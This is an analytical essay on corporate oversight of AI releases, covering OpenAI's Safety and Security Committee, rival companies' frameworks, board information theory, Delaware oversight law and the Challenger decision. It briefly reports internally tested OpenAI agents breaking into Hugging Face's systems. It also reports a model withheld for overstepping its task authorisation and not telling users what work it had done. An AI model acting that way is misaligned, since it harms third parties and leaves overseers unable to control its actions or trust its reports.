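Under paragraph 9, the SSC stays inside the nonprofit and is to have "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. A contract between the nonprofit and the company is supposed to set out the details. California gets a copy, but OpenAI has not published the contract or the 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, points out that OpenAI has never publicly explained which decisions count as "safety and security".

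The missing details matter because a right to approve is stronger than a right to halt. Suppose management wants to launch a model on Wednesday, and on Tuesday two committee members ask for another test. If the launch needs the committee's approval, it waits until the committee decides, which gives management a reason to answer questions quickly. If the committee can only halt launches, the model goes out unless enough members agree by Wednesday to stop it.

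Paragraph 11 gives the committee power to require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release", even when the company's risk thresholds would allow the release. Without this power, management could answer any objection by showing that the model had passed the tests. The committee can now act on a danger that nobody had thought of when the thresholds were set. OpenAI must also tell California before it makes material changes to the committee's authority.

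The memorandum expressly gives the committee the power to halt releases. The committee also oversees development, but the memorandum does not specifically mention stopping a training run or restricting a model that only OpenAI's staff use. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, so a committee that waited for the release decision would have been too late to prevent the break-in.

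Paragraph 10 of the memorandum requires the SSC's chair to be a director of the nonprofit but not of the for-profit company. The chair can attend all the company's board and committee meetings, and receives the information its directors regularly get, along with any additional safety information they receive. Paragraph 14 required at least one more director to serve only on the nonprofit's board within a year. But the memorandum does not protect Kolter from losing his position as chair, and the duty to warn California about changes to the committee's authority does not clearly cover changes to its membership.

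Paragraph 13 requires the company to give the nonprofit the staff help, research access and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. On paper, a committee that wanted to run its own tests of a model could ask for computing power and engineers, and the executives whose model it was testing would not make the final decision.

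### The record of its use

For a long time, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the committee had ever used its power. In *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025), Kolter confirmed that the committee could request delays until the company met certain conditions. He declined to say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings were confidential.

He said more under oath in May 2026, when he testified in *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit that Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, had brought against the company. Not For Private Gain quotes him as saying that twice "we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that on many other occasions, the committee's requests for information or more data before its final review had also delayed the model. He added that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

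Kolter's testimony is the best public evidence that the SSC does more than automatically approve releases, because he was speaking in court about delays that had actually happened. His mention of a "final review" also suggests that launches normally wait for the committee, which is closer to a right to approve than a right to halt. But he is describing his own committee, and the public does not know which models it delayed, for how long or why. It is also unclear whether the two formal requests came before or after the 2025 agreements.

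The absence of pushback is harder to interpret, because management may accept that the committee has the final word, or the requests may have been easy to grant, such as an extra week for a test that the safety team already wanted. A veto is seriously tested only when it would deny management something it badly wants, and Kolter's testimony does not establish that this has happened. Outsiders also can't calculate an override rate, since they don't know how many releases the committee reviewed.

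Astra, released in September 2026, was a harder case. OpenAI had rated the model Critical for cybersecurity, and the Hugging Face break-in had happened only weeks earlier. By OpenAI's account, the company delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards. It paused some training for two weeks and held back some larger runs for longer, restarting the biggest on 28 August. On 1 September it announced that the safeguards were good enough for release.

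OpenAI's announcement presents all of this as the company's own work and does not mention the SSC. *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report that draws on TechCrunch, states that the committee has the final say on releases such as Astra. If that is right, the committee approved the launch or at least chose not to stop it. But Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent security incidents, and OpenAI did not answer when TechCrunch asked what he thought of the company's approach to safety. The committee may have insisted on some of the delays, or management may have told it about them afterward.

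Later that month OpenAI held back Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the limits of its task and authorisation, or for telling users what work it had done. Jain also described a trade-off, because a model that stops whenever it might be exceeding its authority can become lazy and give up at the first difficulty. Jain said GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at persisting.

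OpenAI therefore gave up the release over a fault it might have been tempted to tolerate. Jain spoke for the company, and the CBS report does not mention the SSC, but the committee could have played a part. A few difficult questions from its members before its final review might have persuaded management to withdraw the model, and the public announcement would have looked the same.

### Part-time directors and overlapping boards

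Critics of the SSC mostly accept that its formal powers are strong, but they doubt that its members have the time, help and independence to use them.

All the members are part-time directors, and as of September 2026 Not For Private Gain had found no public evidence of staff dedicated to helping them oversee the company. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires in March 2026, and those the coalition could identify worked on grants and general operations. The nonprofit had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in the same trial that the for-profit company is the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety", and called the nonprofit "a grantmaking organization".

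Taylor was answering a question about whether the nonprofit had staff for safety research, so his reply may not reflect how he sees its role as overseer. Part-time directors are also normal on company boards, and the SSC can get help from OpenAI's own safety teams, though they work for the company under review. A committee with even three or four analysts of its own could read the reports more closely than its members have time to and repeat a test that seemed doubtful. The outside assessors who began work in November, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, might do some of this work if their findings reach the committee directly.

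Not For Private Gain is an advocacy coalition. One of its authors, Nathan Calvin, was among the critics O'Brien interviewed in 2025, and he was "cautiously optimistic" at the time, particularly if Kolter's committee could hire staff. The lack of public evidence of staff is also only weak evidence that the committee has none, but OpenAI could easily refute the criticism by publishing a headcount.

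The overlap between the boards is better documented. Nearly all the nonprofit's directors also sit on the for-profit board. They are supposed to supervise the company on behalf of the mission while also serving as its directors, a role that includes considering investors' interests except in safety decisions. The memorandum addresses this with annual training on the duties they owe to each board. The training probably reduces honest confusion about which duty applies, but it will do little for a director who is reluctant to vote against a launch she has already discussed, and perhaps supported, on the other board.

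The overlap also weakens the promise of resources in paragraph 13. If the company refused to lend the committee engineers, the nonprofit's board would settle the dispute, and most of the people voting would also be directors of the company.

Some directors also have business ties to OpenAI. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are OpenAI customers. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critics' website, cites trial documents showing that D'Angelo held shares in Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI. These ties don't prove that a financial interest has influenced a safety decision, but they mean that under the rule in paragraph 8, some directors are expected to disregard interests that are partly their own.

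### Paul Christiano and the first annual report

On 9 September 2026 OpenAI's nonprofit appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). Christiano helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training language models on people's judgements, while he worked at OpenAI between 2017 and 2021. He later founded the Alignment Research Center and advised the US government on AI. He can observe the for-profit board's meetings but does not vote on that board, according to *Paul Christiano entra nel consiglio OpenAI* (2026).

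Christiano's appointment met the requirement for a second director who serves only on the nonprofit's board, about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card* calls this the bare minimum, since nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors still sit on both boards. The balance on the committee probably matters more. If the four earlier members all stayed, Christiano made it five, and he and Kolter would need a third vote to halt a release, from a member who also sits on the for-profit board. This assumes that the committee decides by simple majority, which OpenAI has not confirmed.

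The appointment changed the committee's expertise and probably its willingness to object. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and he lists slowing development as one thing developers can do about it. Someone with those views is unlikely to approve a launch just because management wants it. He also writes that joining is neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that people should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", but so far the committee's own work gives outsiders very little to verify.

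Paragraph 17 of the memorandum requires the for-profit company to publish a report on OpenAI's mission at least once a year, which could tell the public more about the SSC. OpenAI had not published the first report when the coalition Not For Private Gain reviewed the company's compliance in September 2026. The coalition wants the report to explain when the committee has delayed releases, how much staff and money it has, and when it learned of the year's security incidents.

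OpenAI could satisfy the memorandum without answering any of these questions. The reports must "demonstrate its progress toward its mission", but the text does not require them to cover the committee. Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*, by a scholar of nonprofit accountability, notes that a public benefit corporation's board decides what to report about the company's benefits and harms. The directors would therefore be reporting on their own performance, and they would omit the hardest part of it if they covered only charitable grants and new products.

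### Anthropic's officer and trust

Anthropic has no equivalent of the SSC. Under the May 2025 version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, the key figure besides the chief executive was the Responsible Scaling Officer. Staff sent both of them reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards. The officer's duties included "approving relevant model training or deployment decisions" and making sure the policy had enough resources. Before deploying a model, the two shared their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body meant to represent the public interest.

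On paper, the officer can veto a decision by withholding approval, which OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group cannot do. But Stelling and colleagues could not tell from the policy whether the officer is one of the decision-makers or an independent check on them. Banks and other regulated businesses keep these roles separate, because a person who shares responsibility for launching a product is badly placed to judge whether it should launch. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. A co-founder is harder to dismiss or intimidate than an ordinary employee, but he also has more reason to want the company to succeed commercially.

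Under the 2025 policy, the board approved changes to the policy in consultation with the trust, but neither had to approve individual releases. The trust's stronger power is choosing directors. When Anthropic introduced the trust in 2023, it said that the trustees would eventually be able to elect a majority of the board, and that a large enough majority of shareholders could alter the trust without the trustees' consent. Replacing directors is unlikely to affect a launch that is a week away, but over several years it could determine whether the chief executive answers to people who would back a refusal.

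Anthropic replaced this policy in February 2026 with a version that dropped its commitment to pause on its own, though it published extensive reasons for the change. According to Stokel-Walker's article on the company's stock market listing, the chief executive or someone he designates has the power to refuse a release. The listing, expected on 18 November according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), would also bring in public shareholders. How much the trust can still do for safety will depend on whether it keeps its right to choose directors despite shareholders' pressure for growth.

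### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The 2025 frameworks of the other three companies contain much less about who can refuse a release. Google DeepMind's refers to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" without identifying them. Meta's has fairly clear rules for when a model may go ahead and mentions a leadership team, but it creates no standing group to challenge that team's decisions. xAI's has only vague release rules, and Stelling and colleagues found no structured way for risk reports to reach senior management or the board.

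Any of these boards could probably order its chief executive to cancel a launch, because directors have general authority over a company's managers. OpenAI's agreements add a named committee with a standing duty to review safety, a right to information and a rule about which reasons count. Without these, directors may not hear about a doubtful launch until after it happens. Meta's directors also face the obstacle that Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes, so he could replace them if they overruled him.

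The table compares the five companies. OpenAI's row describes its position in late 2026, and the others mainly follow the frameworks of 2025.

| Company | Who decides on a release | Who else can halt it | Who appoints and removes them | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Management, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group | The SSC | The nonprofit's board, most of whose members also sit on the for-profit board | Two formal requests for delay, and other delays while the SSC waited for information |
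| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board, through its general authority | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects some directors and shareholders elect the rest | No halt by the board is known |
| Google DeepMind | "Appropriate corporate governance bodies", not identified | No separate body named | Not specified | No halt by a board is known |
| Meta | A leadership team | The board, through its general authority | Shareholders, with Zuckerberg controlling most votes | No halt by the board is known |
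| xAI | Not clearly specified | No separate body named | Not specified | No halt by a board is known |

### What a score for a framework can measure

Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each criterion could receive a score from 0%, for no mention, to 100%. A score of 25% meant that a framework partly addressed the point with little information, and 90% meant that it gave comprehensive detail. One researcher first assessed the governance criteria and another assessed the rest, then two more checked all the scores for consistency. The overall score is a weighted average in which four areas count equally: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process.

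Overall scores were low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. On governance alone, Anthropic scored 49%, OpenAI 35%, xAI 16%, Meta 15% and Google DeepMind 12%. A company that copied the best governance provision from each of its competitors would have scored 75%, so most of the missing arrangements already existed somewhere in the industry.

OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver each scored 90% on board risk committees. Anthropic scored 25% because its board received reports but had no designated risk committee, and the other nine companies scored 10% or less. Anthropic scored 75% on the criterion for an executive risk officer, while OpenAI and many other companies had nothing comparable. Anthropic's trust also earned it 75% on a separate criterion for oversight bodies outside the board. Its score for board committees therefore does not reflect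 its choice of a different structure, though that structure has less direct power over a release.

Naver and OpenAI both score 90% for quite different rules. Naver's framework gives the final decision to the board or its risk management committee, so a launch has to wait for the directors. OpenAI's leaves the decision with management and lets the board reverse it, so the directors have to notice a bad decision and act in time.

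Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they scored only the commitments in each framework, so a company could score badly despite careful practices, or well with a detailed policy that it ignored. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without documentation despite having committed to share its evaluation results. The researchers also checked whether a process existed but did not judge its quality. Some scores were close calls between adjacent levels. The study also discloses that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third overall.

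These limits are especially serious for board committees. The study measured the wording of OpenAI's framework, which does not show how many hours the SSC's members work, whether they have staff, or whether they have ever delayed a model. Kolter testified about the two delays five months after the study first appeared, and OpenAI's score would still have been 90% if he had testified that the committee had never delayed anything.

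## How a board depends on what management tells it

A committee that can halt a release will do so only if it learns that something is wrong. Most of what directors know about an AI system comes from the executives who want to release it, so a board can have strong formal powers and still approve nearly everything management proposes. This can happen even if the directors are diligent and the executives never lie.

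### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models this problem mathematically. It defines "formal authority" as the right to decide and "real authority" as effective control over decisions. In the model, a principal has formal authority, while an agent looks for options and proposes one. A board and its management are one of the paper's examples.

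The company can carry out one project or none. At first, all the possible projects look alike to management and the board, and some are bad enough that neither would pick one blindly. Management studies the projects and, with probability *e*, learns what each would bring to both sides. Otherwise it learns nothing. The board does its own study and learns the same things with probability *E*.

If the board is informed about the projects, it chooses the one it likes best, whatever management wants. If only management is informed, it proposes its own favourite, and the board approves because it expects that choice to be better than doing nothing. The directors know they might have preferred another project, but they can't tell which. If neither side is informed, no project goes ahead.

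The board's expected payoff is

*u*ₚ = *E* × *B* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × *α* × *B* − *g*ₚ(*E*),

and management's is

*u*ₐ = *E* × *β* × *b* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × *b* − *g*ₐ(*e*).

*B* is what the board gains from its favourite project, and *b* is what management gains from its favourite, such as perks or career prospects. When management's favourite goes ahead, the board can expect only a fraction *α* of *B*. When the board's favourite goes ahead, management can expect a fraction *β* of *b*. Both fractions are above 0 and at most 1, and higher values mean the two sides want more similar things. The last terms, *g*ₚ(*E*) and *g*ₐ(*e*), are the time and effort each side's study takes.

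Suppose *E* is 0.2 and *e* is 0.9. The board decides in 20% of cases. Management decides in (1 − 0.2) × 0.9 = 72%, and in the other 8% nothing happens. The board has the formal right to decide every time, but management has real authority in most cases. If the directors study harder and raise *E* to 0.5 while *e* stays the same, management's share falls to (1 − 0.5) × 0.9 = 45%.

However, *e* will probably fall as *E* rises. Management's knowledge affects the choice only when the board is uninformed, so management's reward for learning a little more is (1 − *E*) × *b*. Raising *E* from 0.2 to 0.5 cuts that reward from 0.8*b* to 0.5*b*, and executives who expect the board to overrule them will put less work into finding good options.

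Suppose that *e* falls in the same proportion as the reward, from 0.9 to about 0.56. The share of cases in which neither side finds a project then rises from 8% to 22%. If the two sides want similar things, with *α* at 0.9, the board's expected gain, not counting the effort of its own study, falls from about 0.85*B* to 0.75*B*, so it would have done better to leave management alone. If *α* is 0.5, the gain rises from 0.56*B* to about 0.64*B*. Closer supervision is therefore most worthwhile where the board has most reason to disagree with management, such as over a launch that executives badly want and that may be unsafe.

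Supervision does not always discourage effort. Aghion and Tirole point out that if everyone knows in advance which actions are wrong, as with embezzlement, closer checking makes people behave better. The same applies when a board checks whether a required safety test took place. The board has more reason to worry about discouraging its staff if it starts redesigning their research programme.

Management can also influence *E* through what it tells the board, and an executive who knows exactly which project he wants has a reason to say little. In the payoff function above, a small increase in *E* changes management's payoff by (*β* − *e*) × *b* per unit. With *e* at 0.9, management gains from a better-informed board only if *β* is above 0.9, meaning the board's favourite project is worth more than 90% as much to management as its own.

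Aghion and Tirole show that the more urgent a decision is, the more likely a principal, such as a board, is to approve it after a cursory look. They add that directors who get involved only when the documents arrive usually have to approve the annual report. A safety committee that first hears about a model in the week of its launch would face the same pressure to approve it.

The theory assumes that an uninformed board approves management's proposal because it expects to gain from it. That may not hold for dangerous AI, where a reckless launch could be far worse than no launch. Aghion and Tirole consider a variant in which one of the options would harm the principal, here the board. The board can then refuse to approve anything until management shows that its proposal is not the harmful one. This gives even an uninformed board some real power, and it is essentially what a company does when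 it requires a safety case before a launch. But it works only with what Aghion and Tirole call "hard" information, which the board can verify, and not with "soft" information, which is only a suggestion.

### What OpenAI's directors said they were not told

Directors rarely describe in public what their chief executive kept from them. Several former OpenAI directors did so under oath in *Musk v. Altman* in May 2026. Two of them, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had voted to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023.

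Toner testified that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch through social media, according to the Daily Journal. Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman* reports her testimony that Altman did not give the board "candid and complete information about the safety risks" of OpenAI's products. She also said, "I was used to the board not being informed about things." Shivon Zilis, a director until 2023, recalled that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*.

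If that is right, the directors had even less influence over ChatGPT than the uninformed board in Aghion and Tirole's theory, which at least has a proposal to approve. If a rule had required the board's consent to the launch, management would have had to tell the directors about it.

McCauley said that OpenAI's structure depended on its leaders to keep the board informed, but that "we had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", according to Piedmont Exedra. If directors distrust the chief executive and can't check what he says, more briefings from him won't help much.

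Disclosure wasn't always enough. Zilis described a proposed energy deal with Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had a financial interest. The board knew about both men's interests, and neither man voted on the deal. Zilis still considered it a "major bet on a speculative technology". To judge whether she was right, the directors would have needed someone who understood fusion and didn't work for Altman.

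Altman testified, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. When Musk's lawyer told him that business associates had called him deceptive and a liar, he replied that he had heard people say that. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that OpenAI argued Musk was mainly trying to undermine a competitor to his own AI company. These statements don't establish whether Altman told the directors about ChatGPT.

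The directors' accounts warrant some caution. Toner and McCauley were defending their own decision to dismiss Altman, and Musk's lawyers called them to help his case. Zilis works for Neuralink, one of Musk's companies, and has four children with him. But she conceded points that helped OpenAI, including that she knew of no promise to keep it a nonprofit. Her account of ChatGPT's launch also matches Toner's.

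On 18 May 2026, a nine-person jury found after two hours that Musk had sued too late. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jury did not rule on the merits (Fortune, 2026). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, and Bloomberg Law reported that the case was heading to appeal with its core claims untested.

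If the directors were right about what Altman withheld, a Delaware ruling of April 2026 suggests that they could lawfully dismiss him for it. The case concerned Market Basket, a New England supermarket chain. Its chief executive was very successful, but he resisted the board's oversight and its access to information, and he gave employees about $15 million in bonuses without the board's knowledge. The directors also had reports that managers close to him were planning to repeat a damaging employee walkout from 2014. They suspended him and later dismissed him. Mondaq's *Board Authority Prevails Over Performance In CEO Removal* explains that the court upheld both decisions and noted that the directors had spent a long time engaging with him and had documented their concerns.

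OpenAI's directors gave in to pressure from employees and investors, and a court's approval would not have stopped staff from threatening to resign. Firing a chief executive is also a poor way to get information, since a board has to become very worried before it does so.

### What Delaware law requires directors to find out

Many large American companies, including OpenAI's for-profit business and Anthropic, are Delaware corporations. Delaware's courts impose a duty of oversight on directors, usually called the *Caremark* duty after a 1996 case. Directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings the company's central risks, and any illegal conduct, to their attention. They also must not ignore clear warnings ("red flags") in bad faith. Shareholders who think directors have failed in this duty can sue them on the company's behalf.

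Such suits are hard to win. *Duty of Oversight* (2026) recounts that the judge in *Caremark* called this kind of claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff. The main obstacle is proving bad faith, which means showing that directors consciously neglected their duty. Even gross negligence does not meet that standard.

*Marchand v. Barnhill*, a 2019 decision of the Delaware Supreme Court, shows how shareholders can overcome this obstacle. Blue Bell Creameries had sold ice cream contaminated with the bacterium listeria, and three people had died. Management had received ten listeria reports in the year before the outbreak, but the complaint alleged that none of them reached the board (VanHofwegen, *Marchand v. Barnhill*). The court let the suit proceed, concluding that the alleged facts supported an inference that the board "failed to implement any system to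 monitor Blue Bell's food safety performance or compliance" (quoted in Pusey, 2019, *Stockholder Suit Against Blue Bell Revived*). The directors' ignorance was no defence, because they had a duty to set up a system for getting such reports to the board.

The case went to trial in early 2026. A Blue Bell executive testified that after the company found possible contamination in 2011, the chief executive at the time stopped further testing and distributed the products for sale, according to Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Exec Says Then-CEO Rejected Testing* (2026). In *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026), Bloomberg Law still expected the directors to win, although their testimony had raised the court's doubts about the reporting system.

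A shareholder suit against Boeing's directors shows how much a reporting system matters. After two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing hundreds of people, shareholders alleged that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and no regular process for hearing about it. Delaware's Court of Chancery let the case proceed in 2021, and it ended that year in one of the largest settlements of its type.

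Boeing meanwhile created an Aerospace Safety Committee of independent directors with relevant expertise. Then, in January 2024, a panel called a door plug blew off a 737 MAX in flight. Employees repairing rivets had removed four bolts and not put them back. Shareholders sued again, but on 13 August 2026 the Delaware Court of Chancery ruled for the directors before trial (*In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*).

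For years, the board had received reports that employees were failing to properly certify manufacturing steps and record the removal of parts. Management kept working on the problem without much improvement. The shareholders called these reports red flags that the directors had ignored. The judge thought they could equally be evidence that the reporting system worked, and warned, "If everything is a red flag, then nothing is." She reasoned that directors who set up a reasonable system and follow its reports have met their basic duty, even if their response is flawed.

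The reason for this approach is sensible. If every frank report could become evidence against the directors, they would want fewer frank reports. But the approach also means the duty of oversight does more to make directors listen than to make them act well on what they hear.

Directors are more exposed to liability if they knowingly let illegal conduct continue for money. In a 2025 case about Regions Bank, the board allegedly took a year and a half to end an illegal practice while the bank looked for ways to replace the revenue. The court let the claim proceed and treated a former executive's complaint as a red flag. Yim, Cohen and Weiden contrast this case with the Boeing ruling, in which the court saw no deliberate decision to break the law, in *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*.

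Nobody knows yet how judges will apply these rules to AI. Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026) report in *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* that, as of 14 May 2026, no Delaware court had decided a claim that directors failed to oversee AI risk. The Court of Chancery decided a fraud case involving AI that spring, which Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Rejects AI Washing and Hype in Fraud Case* (2026) describes as a warning to companies that exaggerate what their AI can do.

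Dangerous capabilities are as central to an AI developer as food safety is to an ice cream maker. A court would probably expect the developer's board to have a committee responsible for them, regular reports, a rule about which incidents management must report at once, and minutes showing that directors discussed them. Akin Gump's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* adds that piecemeal oversight by operating teams would not be enough, because the board needs a view of the whole company.

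This would leave a large gap for AI safety. The red flags in these cases are warnings of illegal conduct or serious harm to the company. A company that crosses its own voluntary red line may not have broken any law, and a court could treat the decision as an ordinary business risk. Shareholders would have a stronger case if a statute required the company to follow its safety framework. OpenAI's nonprofit also has no shareholders who could sue its directors, so oversight of the nonprofit depends more on the attorneys general.

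### Routes around the chief executive

A board can learn more than the chief executive tells it, most simply by meeting the safety officer privately. Company boards already do something similar in financial oversight. The New York Stock Exchange requires the audit committees of listed companies to meet separately with management, the internal auditors and the outside auditors.

A safety officer's meetings with the board committee work better on a fixed schedule. If she has to ask for a meeting, management can infer that she has a complaint. If she meets the committee every month, nobody outside the room can tell whether she raised anything. She may still hold back if the chief executive controls her pay. The chair of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can attend the for-profit company's board meetings, where he can hear what executives tell directors but not what staff told the executives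 beforehand.

Directors can also see test results directly. If Blue Bell's laboratory had sent positive listeria results to a board committee at the same time as to management, the directors would have known about them. At an AI company, the safety team could send the committee the results of agreed tests, with the date and model version, before management writes its summary. The committee should also learn which planned tests the company skipped. The testimony about Blue Bell's chief executive suggests a further weakness, because access to results is useless if the chief executive can stop the tests. The committee therefore also needs the power to order tests.

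Raw results can easily overwhelm part-time directors, so they also need experts whom the committee itself hires and pays. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, an expert lowers *g*ₚ, the effort it takes the board to become informed. Aghion and Tirole also find that when several principals share the benefit of a good decision, each may leave the studying to the others. A committee can reduce this problem by assigning one director to question the experts on each release.

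Under Boeing's reforms, its Product and Services Safety Organization reports directly to the board's safety committee as well as to the chief engineer, according to Mondaq's *Delaware Court Reaffirms Deference To Directors In Risk Management Cases*. Yet the record-keeping problems continued, and in 2024 the door plug blew off. We can't tell from one company's experience whether the reforms prevented other failures, but Boeing's case shows that a board can receive plenty of information about a problem and still not fix it.

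A chief executive may object that private channels undermine him and encourage staff to take every disagreement to the board. The concern is reasonable, given what Aghion and Tirole find about initiative. They suggest that a superior can build a reputation for overruling people only on important matters. A safety committee could therefore use private meetings to gather information, leave day-to-day instructions to management, and step in only when a release or training run looks unsafe.

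### When an approved system changes

Even good information goes out of date. *Board Oversight of AI*, Erpenbach's 2026 post for the University of Oxford's law faculty, argues that a company may keep a system's approval on file while the system's job changes. Staff might start using a document-summarising tool to rank documents, or defer so much to a decision-support tool that it effectively makes the decision. A supplier's routine update can also change how a system behaves without prompting a new review. The board's records would still accurately describe what it approved, but not how the company now uses the system.

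Erpenbach recommends that boards treat major updates, changes of supplier and new connections to other software as possible reasons to reopen an approval. At each review, directors should ask what the system now does, who relies on it and whether its role is still the one they approved. She argues for this without data on how often approvals become outdated, but frequent updates make the problem plausible. If a system gets 20 updates a year and each has an independent 3% chance of changing the system's role, the chance that the role stays the same all year is 0.97²⁰, or about 54%.

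A board can't review every update, so it has to choose which changes to review. Some are fairly obvious, such as giving an agent access to payments, letting it act without human approval, or offering an internal model to outside customers. People will disagree about others. According to Toner, Altman told OpenAI's board that GPT-4 Turbo, a new version of an existing model, did not need a safety review. If management alone decides what counts as a new system, it also decides when the board conducts another review.

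## How pressure moves or overrides a red line

A company sets a red line in advance because it expects pressure later. When a launch is close, the people who want to go ahead can demand a different standard of proof, bypass approval, reinterpret the rule, rewrite it, or get used to the warnings. The best-documented example of demanding a different standard of proof comes from NASA, and examples of the rest come from the leading AI companies.

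### Challenger and the burden of proof

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA by teleconference not to launch *Challenger* the next morning. They worried that cold would harden the O-rings, the rubber seals in the boosters' joints, and make them seal more slowly. On the coldest earlier launch, with the seals at 53°F (12°C), more hot gas had leaked past them than on any launch before it, so the engineers recommended not launching below that temperature. The forecast for the morning was several degrees below freezing.

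NASA's managers objected. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project, asked, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" Thiokol's staff left the call for about half an hour to confer privately. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, repeated their objections to the launch. A senior manager then told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to "take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat". Lund had opposed the launch, but he and three other managers now supported it. The company's senior representative at the launch site refused to sign the new recommendation, so a manager in Utah signed it. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

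The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the Challenger accident, published the participants' testimony in its 1986 report. Boisjoly said that engineers normally had to show that a launch was safe, but that night they had to prove it was unsafe. Lund said they had tried to prove that the joint would fail and could not. By the end of the half-hour break, Thiokol had accepted a different standard of proof, although the seals were no safer than before.

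Changing the standard of proof can be enough to change the decision. Suppose the evidence suggests a 20% chance of disaster. A board that allows a launch only if the chance is below 1% would stop it, but a board that stops a launch only if the chance is above 90% would let it go ahead. Most evidence about a new technology falls between such extremes, so whoever sets the burden of proof often decides the outcome.

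The engineers could have made a stronger case with the data they had. They concentrated on flights with damaged seals, but the commission compared all the flights. Heat had damaged seals on all four flights at 63°F or below, and on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would be 35/10,626, or about 0.3%. This figure slightly overstates the evidence, because the line between cold and warm flights was chosen after seeing the results.

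Mulloy also complained, reasonably, that Thiokol was proposing a new launch criterion on the eve of a launch. NASA and Thiokol had never agreed on a minimum temperature for the seals, so the engineers had to propose one and defend it within hours.

### Normalisation of deviance

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan looks for the origins of the decision in the years before it. She describes a "normalisation of deviance", in which people come to accept departures from what they once expected because earlier departures did no harm. The joint's designers had not expected any damage to the seals. When damage appeared in 1981, engineers studied it, judged that the joint still had a safety margin and cleared the next flight. Later damage looked less alarming because it resembled damage they had already accepted.

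Vaughan argues that the managers mostly followed NASA's procedures and did not knowingly gamble with lives. The Rogers Commission emphasized the night before the launch, and concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed itself to accommodate a major customer. Both accounts can be right, because NASA's pressure probably worked better on people who had already approved several flights after finding damage.

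Seven safe flights with damaged seals were weak evidence that the damage was acceptable. If each flight had carried a 5% risk of disaster, the chance of all seven returning safely would have been 0.95⁷, or about 70%. NASA later came to tolerate insulating foam hitting the shuttle during launch, and a foam strike led to the loss of *Columbia* and its crew in 2003. The board that investigated the accident drew on Vaughan's work.

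### The GPT-4 test in India

OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety board that was supposed to review new models before release. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified in *Musk v. Altman* that GPT-4 reached users in India before the board had reviewed it. She thought this particular model posed little risk.

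In 2024, Microsoft first denied to the New York Times that the tests had used GPT-4, then acknowledged that its Bing search engine had used an early version of the model without prior review by the safety board. According to Keach Hagey's biography of Sam Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), OpenAI's independent directors found out only because an employee stopped one of them on the way out of a board meeting.

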